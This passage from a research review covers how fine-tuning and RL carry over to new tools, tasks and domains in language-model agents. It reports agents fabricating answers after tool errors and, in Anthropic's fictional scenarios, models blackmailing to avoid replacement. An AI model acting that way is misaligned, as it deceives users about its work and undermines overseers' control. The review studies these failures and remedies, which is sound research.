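The SFT agent relied more on familiar names with further training, and both agents became worse at handling empty results. The SFT agent also did much worse when the task changed from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, even though the sequence of steps had the same structure. The RL agent failed most clearly when the tool order was reversed. It often followed the old order even though the documentation gave the new one.

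Lv and colleagues suggest that RL forces an agent to read tool descriptions because wrong calls lower its reward. But the names and descriptions also matched throughout RL training, so an agent could earn the reward by remembering the names. RL may instead have changed the model less and left more of its original reading ability intact, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results would suggest. Measuring how far each agent had moved from the starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

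### Impossible tasks and training on faults

Some changes make a task impossible, such as when a necessary tool breaks and has no substitute. An agent should then stop and report the problem, but neither agent did this reliably. The SFT agent typically answered as though the tool had worked. The RL agent often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable, then invented an answer anyway.

The RL agent's behaviour is consistent with its reward, 80% of which depended on the correct answer and 20% on the format. Every training task had an answer, so refusing never earned that 80%. The same incentive makes question-answering models guess, but this agent had just read an explicit error message.

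Lv and colleagues tried to correct these failures by altering 30% of the SFT examples. Some of the altered examples contained a misleading or outdated tool result followed by the right correction, some contained an unrecoverable error followed by a refusal, and others used reworded tool names and descriptions. The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from the ordinary tasks.

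| Model | Forbidden tool | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| SFT on ordinary examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| SFT with 30% altered examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Refusals were already rare, and ordinary SFT nearly eliminated them. Training on the altered examples almost completely solved that problem. The agent still solved most of the changed tasks that it could solve when the tools were ordinary, so its result in the last column did not come from refusing every task, which would also score 100%. It had learned to distinguish a fatal error from a message that recommends another tool.

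Each kind of example mainly improved the behaviour it demonstrated. Training with only the recoverable faults reduced the loss on replacement tools to 3.2 points, but refusals after fatal errors stayed at 1.7%. Training with only the fatal errors raised those refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 36.5 points on replacement tools.

These results show that training agents on faults helps them handle similar faults. The researchers generated the altered examples without using the specific variations in the test, but tool replacement and fatal errors appeared in both training and testing. They also applied the remedy only to SFT. An RL agent might need a reward for refusing impossible tasks, which could again make it refuse too often.

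### Learning to use failed attempts

Another approach is to train the agent to explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-RL, which trains an agent to improve over several attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and a new plan, then starts the task again with its notes and the record of the failure in the prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed during the test.

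Ordinary RL gives no credit to a failed attempt that helps the next one succeed. Jiang and colleagues add a share of later rewards to each attempt. If attempt $n$ earns the reward $g^{(n)}$, its total return is

$$G^{(n)}=g^{(n)}+\gamma g^{(n+1)}+\gamma^2 g^{(n+2)}+\cdots,$$

leaving out a further discount within each attempt. With $\gamma=0.6$ and a reward of 10 for success, a failed first attempt earns 6 points if the second succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. The agent can therefore benefit from opening unfamiliar cupboards on the first attempt, as long as it uses what it finds.

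Qwen3-4B was trained on four kinds of ALFWorld task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and tested on two other kinds. Both RL methods used the same number of attempts in training.

| Success rate (%) | Mean of four trained task types | Cooling an object | Placing two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 59.5 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 83.3 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Meta-RL | 94.4 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

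Ordinary RL improved both unseen task types by about 15 points, and meta-RL added another 23 points on one and 14 on the other. The tasks were new, but the household and the form of the commands were the same as in training. Cooling an object also resembles heating one, with a fridge in place of a microwave. The experiment doesn't show whether the meta-RL agent would do better than an ordinary RL agent in a completely different environment.

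Meta-RL's advantage may also depend on having several attempts. In Jiang and colleagues' WebShop results, the meta-RL agent succeeded less often on the first attempt than the best ordinary RL agent (67.8% compared with 73.4%), but was ahead by the third (89.1% compared with 75.2%). Each new attempt started from the task's original state. A real shop doesn't reset after a purchase, so this kind of exploration is safest in a copy of the website or with actions the agent can undo. Meta-RL training also took about twice as long, because the attempts at a task had to run one after another.

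### Frontier models in new interactive tasks

These experiments used models far weaker than the best available in late 2026, so they don't settle whether frontier models have the same difficulties. Xi and colleagues found that models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had almost the same average gain on new environments, but that range is too narrow to predict what much larger models will do.

Some evidence about frontier models comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive tasks that are meant to be new to the agent. People can solve all of its environments. The best frontier score at the March release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on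 ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model sees at each step. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another with context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control what stays in the model's input as an attempt gets longer. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score still matters to anyone who deploys an agent, because it shows that changing the surrounding software raised the same model's score by 37 points. Some failures in a new environment may therefore come from how the system handles the record of earlier steps, as well as from what the model learned in training.

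The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months shows that poor performance in new interactive environments is not a fixed limit of language-model agents. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the models differ in pretraining, size and fine-tuning, and outsiders can't check whether a developer trained its model on similar tasks. The results also don't include each model's score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether RL in one environment helped or hurt performance in another.

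ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out some of the changes that caused trouble in OpenAgent. It can't test whether an agent refuses an impossible task, because all of its environments are solvable. A high score also doesn't show that the agent will notice when a familiar tool's meaning has changed. To fill part of this gap, a developer could run a frontier model on the benchmark before and after RL on a known set of tools, using the same harness both times, and then repeat the test with some of those tools renamed or broken.

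## How far training on human preferences carries over

In most of the RL experiments so far, a program checked the models' answers. When developers train a model (the policy) on human judgements instead, its ability to answer new prompts can differ from its reward model's ability to rank answers to them. A reward model trained on news summaries might fail to tell good summaries of legal contracts from bad ones, even if the policy writes good ones. It's also possible for a reward model to correctly favour a good contract summary that the policy would never write. Errors in the reward model matter during RL and in best-of-$n$ sampling, but after RL the policy can answer without a reward model.

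Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the generalisation error of RLHF that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well. Bounds of this kind normally concern new samples from the training distribution, so experiments are needed to show what happens when the distribution changes.

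### InstructGPT with new judges, code and other languages

Some of the earliest evidence comes from InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They tested the models on prompts from customers who had no prompts in the training data. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

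A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had. This suggests the model had learned more than its trainers' personal tastes. But the second group came from the same vendors and agreed with one another 77% of the time, so their preferences are weak evidence about users who would disagree about what a good answer is.

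InstructGPT's fine-tuning data were over 96% English and contained very little code, but the model could still summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a qualitative probe, so there are no success rates to compare with those on ordinary prompts. GPT-3 had probably seen plenty of code and non-English text in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning only had to extend instruction-following to them, which is easier than teaching a new language. The examples also don't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of RLHF.

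RLHF also pushed scores on some public language benchmarks below GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing the RL updates with updates on pretraining text, and the contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as those from the model trained without the mix.

### Imitation, best-of-16 and RLHF compared

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested the stages of training separately. It compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, and RLHF with PPO, using LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For summarisation, the models trained on Reddit posts, and the new test set was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, the study used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and two new test sets: AlpacaEval, which is a mixture of public instruction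 sets, and a set of instructions with several steps that often build on each other.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won.

| Shift | Order on the new prompts, best first | Generalisation gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | About equal |
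| AlpacaFarm instructions to multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF gave better answers than SFT on every test set. However, the gap between its performance on the original instructions and on new ones was clearly smaller than SFT's only for the multi-step instructions, which differed most from the originals. The result also depends on the measure. On AlpacaEval, the two methods had about equal gaps, but when GPT-4 compared their answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on the original instructions.

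The multi-step result comes from one test set, and RLHF models tended to write longer answers, which may have helped with instructions that had several parts. The main experiments can't show whether RLHF would keep its advantage if all the answers were the same length.

In summarisation, the reward model seems to have generalised well from Reddit posts to news articles. It picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news comparisons. People also agreed less often about the news summaries, which lowers the best accuracy any reward model could reach. Best-of-16, in which the reward model chooses among 16 summaries from the SFT model, had the same generalisation gap as SFT alone. If both models had become much worse on news, the gap should have been larger. Kirk and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in best-of-16's performance to the SFT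 model, which wrote worse candidate summaries for news.

### Less varied answers

RLHF also made the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post from each model and repeated this for 500 posts. One of their measures converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. For a set of $K$ summaries with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, semantic diversity is

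$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

The embedding-based diversity score is zero if all the embeddings point in the same direction. RLHF outputs were much less diverse than SFT outputs on this measure and on one that counts distinct word sequences. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Some loss of variety is harmless, since a user who wants one good summary doesn't need 16 different ones. But Kirk and colleagues also compared one summary from each of the 500 posts, and RLHF's summaries were again somewhat more alike. The model tended towards a common style whatever the post was about. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but did not have this problem on the first two measures, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause.

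When Kirk and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a larger KL penalty, performance fell and so did the diversity of summaries of the same post. They don't explain this result, which is surprising because a larger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

Low diversity also makes best-of-$n$ sampling less useful, since picking the best of 16 nearly identical answers improves little on any one of them. Kirk and colleagues suggest SFT when an application needs many different outputs.

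### From Reddit posts to news with newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested more training methods on two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They started from the pretrained versions and compared SFT with five kinds of preference tuning. In the two online methods, PPO and GRPO, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. The three offline methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, while ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one.

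The study used three pairs of domains, each with a source domain that had human preferences and a target domain that did not. The pairs were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking questions for helpfulness, and requests about cybercrime and physical violence for safety. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries and helpfulness answers against a reference.

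These are Llama's win rates in summarisation when all fine-tuning used Reddit data:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Gap | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | – |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | +20.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | +42.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | +43.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | +42.8 |

Llama already had a gap of 29 points before fine-tuning, so preference tuning can't have created all of the gap seen afterwards. After DPO, the gap was only 2.8 points larger. OLMo's gap before fine-tuning was only 2.6 points on the same articles and references, so the news articles weren't simply harder for every model.

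Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. The last column suggests a more modest conclusion. All three preference-tuned models in the table won between 58% and 60% of the comparisons on news. The gap between Reddit and news is much smaller for GRPO than for DPO because GRPO scored 27 points lower on Reddit. On these scores, a developer who cared only about news would have little reason to prefer either, and one who cared about both would choose DPO. PPO scored 15 points below the SFT model on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to forgetting and unstable training.

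After SFT on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences, OLMo won 87.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap between the two domains grew from 2.6 to 20.9 points, but the win rate on news rose by 27.8 points.

Adding news articles with their reference summaries to Llama's SFT data raised its win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3% without any preference tuning. The order of the SFT data also mattered. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after the reverse order. This is surprising, since one might expect the most recent training to matter most. The researchers suggest that switching to news late disrupted the summarising skill the model had learned from Reddit.

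### Training on a teacher model's answers

Collecting human preferences in every new domain is expensive. Karouzos and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling, which replaces those preferences with answers from a larger model, called the teacher. The teacher answers each prompt from the target domain. The researchers label its answer as preferred and the data set's original reference answer as rejected, without checking whether the teacher's answer is better. They then fine-tune the smaller model on these pairs. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they use only the teacher's answers.

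They also applied the procedure to Reddit posts to test whether a better teacher was enough or whether the examples had to come from the new domain.

| Llama's training data | SFT, win rate on news (%) | DPO, win rate on news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| Teacher's answers to Reddit posts | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| Teacher's answers to news articles | 83.4 | 78.5 |

The teacher's answers to Reddit posts helped a little, but its answers to news articles helped far more. Using a tenth of the news examples gave nearly the same results as using all of them. With SFT, the result was 83.7% with the smaller set and 83.4% with the full set.

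These win rates probably overstate the improvement a reader would notice. The training pairs always rank the teacher's answer above the reference, and the test also compares the model's answer with the reference. If GPT-5-nano favors the teacher's style, a model can score highly by copying it. The Reddit control used the same teacher, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because a style learned on Reddit posts may not have carried over to news articles.

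The trade-off was a severe loss of variety. Semantic diversity, measured as in Kirk and colleagues' study, was 0.46 for Llama after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07–0.08 for the offline methods. It stayed higher with PPO and GRPO, at 0.22 and 0.25.

The DPO model trained on pseudo-labels began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing with "The article discusses", then reported what the author described or advised. A pattern of this kind appeared in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only about 0.2% of the human references. The repetition doesn't lower the win rate because the judge is shown only one summary at a time.

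### Judges that miss the failure

Almost every method seemed to carry over well to the cooking questions. Most gaps stayed within 8 points of zero, and Llama did better on cooking than on engineering even before fine-tuning. But some answers had the wrong style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers gave a long explanation of how fat can run off a pan, smoke and start a fire.

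Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that told the judge to penalise answers written in the style of the wrong domain. The score of the model trained with SFT and DPO on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the DPO model trained on pseudo-labelled cooking questions rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. A small gap can therefore mean that the judge missed what changed. The judge agreed with human annotators on 62% to 80% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, so comparing its ratings with theirs might not have revealed this problem.

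The safety results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not carry over to requests about violence, because the model barely learned to refuse cybercrime requests. The score is the percentage of responses that an automatic moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, so it doesn't show whether the model also refuses harmless requests. With a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences, GRPO raised Llama's score from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. With a reward model trained on pseudo-labels for violence, the scores were 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime.

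### Reward models with new prompts or new answers

A reward model takes both a prompt and an answer as input, and either can be unlike the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two cases. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from a different distribution, as when a reward model trained on Reddit posts scores summaries of news. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different distribution, as when a newer model wrote them.

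They compared two kinds of reward model under such shifts. An explicit reward model is the kind described earlier, with an extra layer that outputs a score. DPO has no such layer, but the policy it trains implies a score for every answer:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

An answer gets a high implicit reward if DPO made it more probable than it was under the reference model. If training triples one answer's probability and leaves another's unchanged, the implicit reward favours the first by $\beta\log 3$. DPO trains the implicit reward with the same loss used for an explicit reward model, so both learn to score the chosen answer $y_c$ above the rejected answer $y_r$.

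Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on three preference data sets, using three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters for each set. They measured how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The table averages their published accuracies over the three training sets.

| Model | Implicit, familiar data | Implicit, new data | Explicit, familiar data | Explicit, new data |
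|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 60.3 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 66.1 | 77.8 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 64.1 | 77.6 | 67.3 |

Implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On new data, the implicit models lost 13 points and the explicit ones 10. The explicit models were ahead there by 2.8 points on average, a small gap compared with either drop. They may have done better because an implicit reward depends on the model's ability to write good answers, and Lin and colleagues cite a conjecture that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

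Part of the drop may come from differences in labeling, since people chose the preferred answers in some of these data sets and GPT-4 chose them in others. If their standards differed, the same pair of answers could have different labels, which is label shift as defined earlier. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two more controlled tests with Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same people had judged. For response shift, they kept the prompts of one data set and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

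### How reinforcement learning changes the answers

RL shifts the distribution of responses even if the prompts never change. Developers usually have people compare answers from the SFT model, then train the policy to write answers that score higher. As training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared.

The KL-penalised objective shows how large this change can be. If $r$ is the reward model's score, the policy that maximises the objective is

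$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

DPO derives its implicit reward by solving for $r$ in the expression for the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model pads one answer in a thousand with invented citations, and the reward model wrongly scores those answers 1 point higher than all others. With $\beta=0.1$, their weight relative to other answers grows by a factor of $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, and they make up 96% of the optimal policy's answers. With $\beta=1$, they make up only 0.3%.

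People comparing the reference model's answers would have seen this kind of padding about once in a thousand, so the reward model had almost no chance to learn that it was bad. Training usually stops before the optimum, but it moves in this direction. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward models address the part of the problem that comes from missing knowledge. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from SFT models.

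A reward model that handles such changes better can lead to a better policy. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. In each round, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The prompts were also new to the reward model. Gemma-2B won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

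### Reward models that ignore the domain

Another approach is to change how the reward model represents its input. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on human preferences from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and answers from a target domain. DIAL gives the model a second output, called a critic, which learns to measure how far apart the two domains are in the network's internal representations. The network learns to shrink that distance while still ranking the source answers correctly. If this works, the critic can no longer distinguish the domains, and the reward has to depend on features that both share.

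Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the reward model's error $\epsilon_T$ in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ is the error in the source domain, $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change as the input changes, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source examples would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. The bound assumes that the same true preferences apply in both domains.

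The tests used Gemma-2B. The last column averages the published scores of reward models trained on preferences from the target domain itself.

| Change (accuracy, %) | Source preferences only | DIAL | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formally rewritten posts to the original posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full data set | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |

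In the language test, DIAL did as well as a model trained on preferences in the new language. The foreign texts were machine translations from English, so the questions and preferred answers were the same. Real users in Korea might ask different questions and prefer different answers. The ten-example test had no domain shift, since both sets came from the same distribution.

DIAL helped much less when the task itself changed, and a reward model trained to score short fragments of arguments had to score long student essays. It raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a simpler method did equally well, and a model trained on essay scores reached 0.86. Making the domains look alike can't supply standards that are missing from the source data, such as how to judge the structure of a whole essay.

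### From chat to tool use

The tests described so far concern single answers. An agent's training may also consist mostly of chat, while its users want it to send emails or change files. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tests place a model in fictional situations where it can reach a goal by doing something harmful. In one, an agent that reads company emails learns that it is due to be replaced and finds information it could use for blackmail. Claude 4 models sometimes took the harmful action.

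At the time, the great majority of the data used to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data with no tool use. Anthropic had found this sufficient for models used mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps in this training largely caused the failures, and that in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which would include stories in which an AI behaves badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

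This resembles the default response in Kang and colleagues' hypothesis, except that the default would come from pretraining, because fine-tuning included too little relevant data.

The researchers then tried several kinds of additional fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three kinds of scenario.

| Additional training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model doesn't take the harmful action | 15% |
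| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The chats in the last row had no tools, and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. They worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. So behaviour learned in chat can carry over to tool use, and the content of the chats matters more than their format. During preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

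The preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF also did poorly in these scenarios, a kind of situation missing from its training data. When the researchers used its scores to select training examples, the results were worse than when they used a language model instructed to reject examples containing the harmful action. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in these scenarios.

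Another experiment used RL and made a smaller change. The researchers took chat prompts with harmful requests and kept the requests the same, but added descriptions of tools that were never useful and made the system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model) more varied. Mixing these prompts into training led to a small but significant improvement on the agent scenarios. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone.

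Most of these experiments used SFT on text that Claude had written, so they don't show that human preferences carry over from chat to tools. The claim about the original RLHF data relies on Anthropic's account of its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the training. The researchers also warn that success on a few scenarios doesn't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

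### When training in one context harms another

Chat-only training might also make behaviour with tools worse. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in an artificial example that RL in one context can destroy performance in another. They gave Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, A and B.

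SFT first trained the model to follow each of two policies about half the time. One policy answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. RL then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but when the same questions were labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero.

The researchers explain this with a model in which RL changes only the weights of fixed policies:

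$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training and the mixture earns $\bar R$, each small update changes $\eta_i$ in proportion to $w_i(r_i-\bar R)$. Suppose both weights $w_i$ are 0.5 and the two policies earn 0.6 and 0 on questions labelled A. The mixture earns 0.3, so the updates are proportional to +0.15 and −0.15. The policy that answers questions labelled A ends up with nearly all the weight. Because that policy refuses questions labelled B, the mixture comes to refuse them too, although no reward ever favoured refusing.

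The questions were identical, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. The same pattern appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. In another version that used years as labels, training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each of those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these links between labels and refusals into the model, and they present the result as proof that such a failure is possible. Their result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining creates similar links, for example between the presence of tools and a different way of behaving. Kutasov and colleagues found no such harm in their RL runs, where training on harmlessness further improved behaviour in the agent scenarios.

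### Human feedback on agents

Hardly any of this evidence comes from agents trained directly on human feedback. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues tested models that write a single answer. Lin and colleagues and Wu and Choudhury mainly tested reward models, and Barzdukas and colleagues used an automatic reward. Anthropic's models are agents trained with RLHF, but the controlled comparisons changed other parts of their training.

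WebGPT's preference data comes closest to agent work, but its contractors compared pairs of finished answers, along with their references, not the searches that led to them. Lin and colleagues used those comparisons as one of their new test sets. Explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B and trained on three other preference sets picked the answer people preferred in 59% to 62% of cases. The study did not include a reward model trained on WebGPT's own comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the error is due to the change in data and how much to the difficulty of judging these answers.

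To test directly how far preference training carries over, researchers could have people compare an agent's complete browsing sessions on one group of websites, train a reward model on these comparisons, and use it for RL. They would then test the agent on other websites with new human judges. The starting model and an SFT agent trained on the first group of websites should take the same test. If the judges also ranked pairs of sessions from the new websites, the researchers could check whether the reward model's rankings still matched theirs. They could then tell whether a poor result came from the policy, the reward model or both.

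## Detecting unfamiliar queries and likely errors

A deployed agent system has to decide whether to show an answer before anyone has checked it. Two kinds of detector can help. One estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, and the other estimates whether the answer will be wrong. These are different estimates, but they are easy to confuse because unfamiliar queries cause many errors.

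### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose developers have fine-tuned a model on English questions of the form "Where did X die?"

| | Model probably right | Model probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Like the fine-tuning data | "Where did Kepler die?" | The same question about an obscure parish organist |
| Unlike the fine-tuning data | The Kepler question in Spanish | "How many days did Kepler live?" |

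A perfect novelty detector would flag the Spanish question, which is unfamiliar but answered correctly, and would not flag the organist question, which is familiar but answered wrongly. A user who wants correct answers therefore needs an error predictor. Novelty detection is still useful because developers build and tune error predictors on past queries, and that tuning may no longer hold for a novel query.

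The usual metric for both kinds of detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an error predictor, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector can have a good AUROC even if its stated probabilities are very inaccurate.

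### Output probabilities and energy scores

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the average negative log probability is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. If "Regensburg" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.16 and the perplexity 1.18.

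Perplexity is a poor test of novelty, because a model can write very predictable text about an input unlike any it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) compared a news-summarising model's perplexity on the kind of data it was trained on with its perplexity on other collections. The distributions overlapped heavily, and one of the new collections had lower perplexity than the familiar data. Perplexity is also a flawed predictor of errors, because a correct answer can look uncertain when its probability is split among many possible wordings.

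Classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, have a related signal. The network computes a score $L_c$ for each class, and its confidence is the largest probability after it converts the scores with the softmax function. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of 10 and 8 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do scores of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the level:

$$S(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{L_c(x)}.$$

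The energy is −10.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second. Training raises the scores of inputs that resemble the training examples, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The method fails when a new input shares the features that produce high scores. A low energy also doesn't indicate whether the chosen class is right.

### Distance from the training data

Another family of detectors compares the network's internal numbers for a new input with those for the training data. Developers run the training inputs through the network, record a vector $z$ for each, and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

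$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

With a single number instead of a vector, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

The formula treats the training data as one cloud around one centre. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that this is wrong for text generation, where the model's internal numbers form several clusters. Suppose half the training queries lie near −5 and half near +5. The mean is then 0 and the standard deviation about 5, so a typical training query has a distance of 1. An unfamiliar query at 0, between the clusters, has a distance of 0, so it appears more familiar than the training queries. In classification, developers can fit a separate cloud to each class, but generated text isn't divided into classes.

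Distance also depends on which differences between queries the network's representations reflect. The question about the organist may be very close to the one about Kepler, since the two differ only in a name.

### Probes trained on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers $h$ and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The simplest is a logistic regression:

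$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b).$$

To fit $w$ and $b$, developers need questions where they know whether the model answered correctly. The probe can then detect signals that don't appear in the output.

The probe is limited by its own training data. If the model got most chemistry questions wrong in that data, the probe may learn to recognise chemistry rather than errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by training a probe on one set of questions and using it on another. Its performance fell, even though all the sets consisted of questions with short factual or numerical answers.

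### Disagreement among sampled answers

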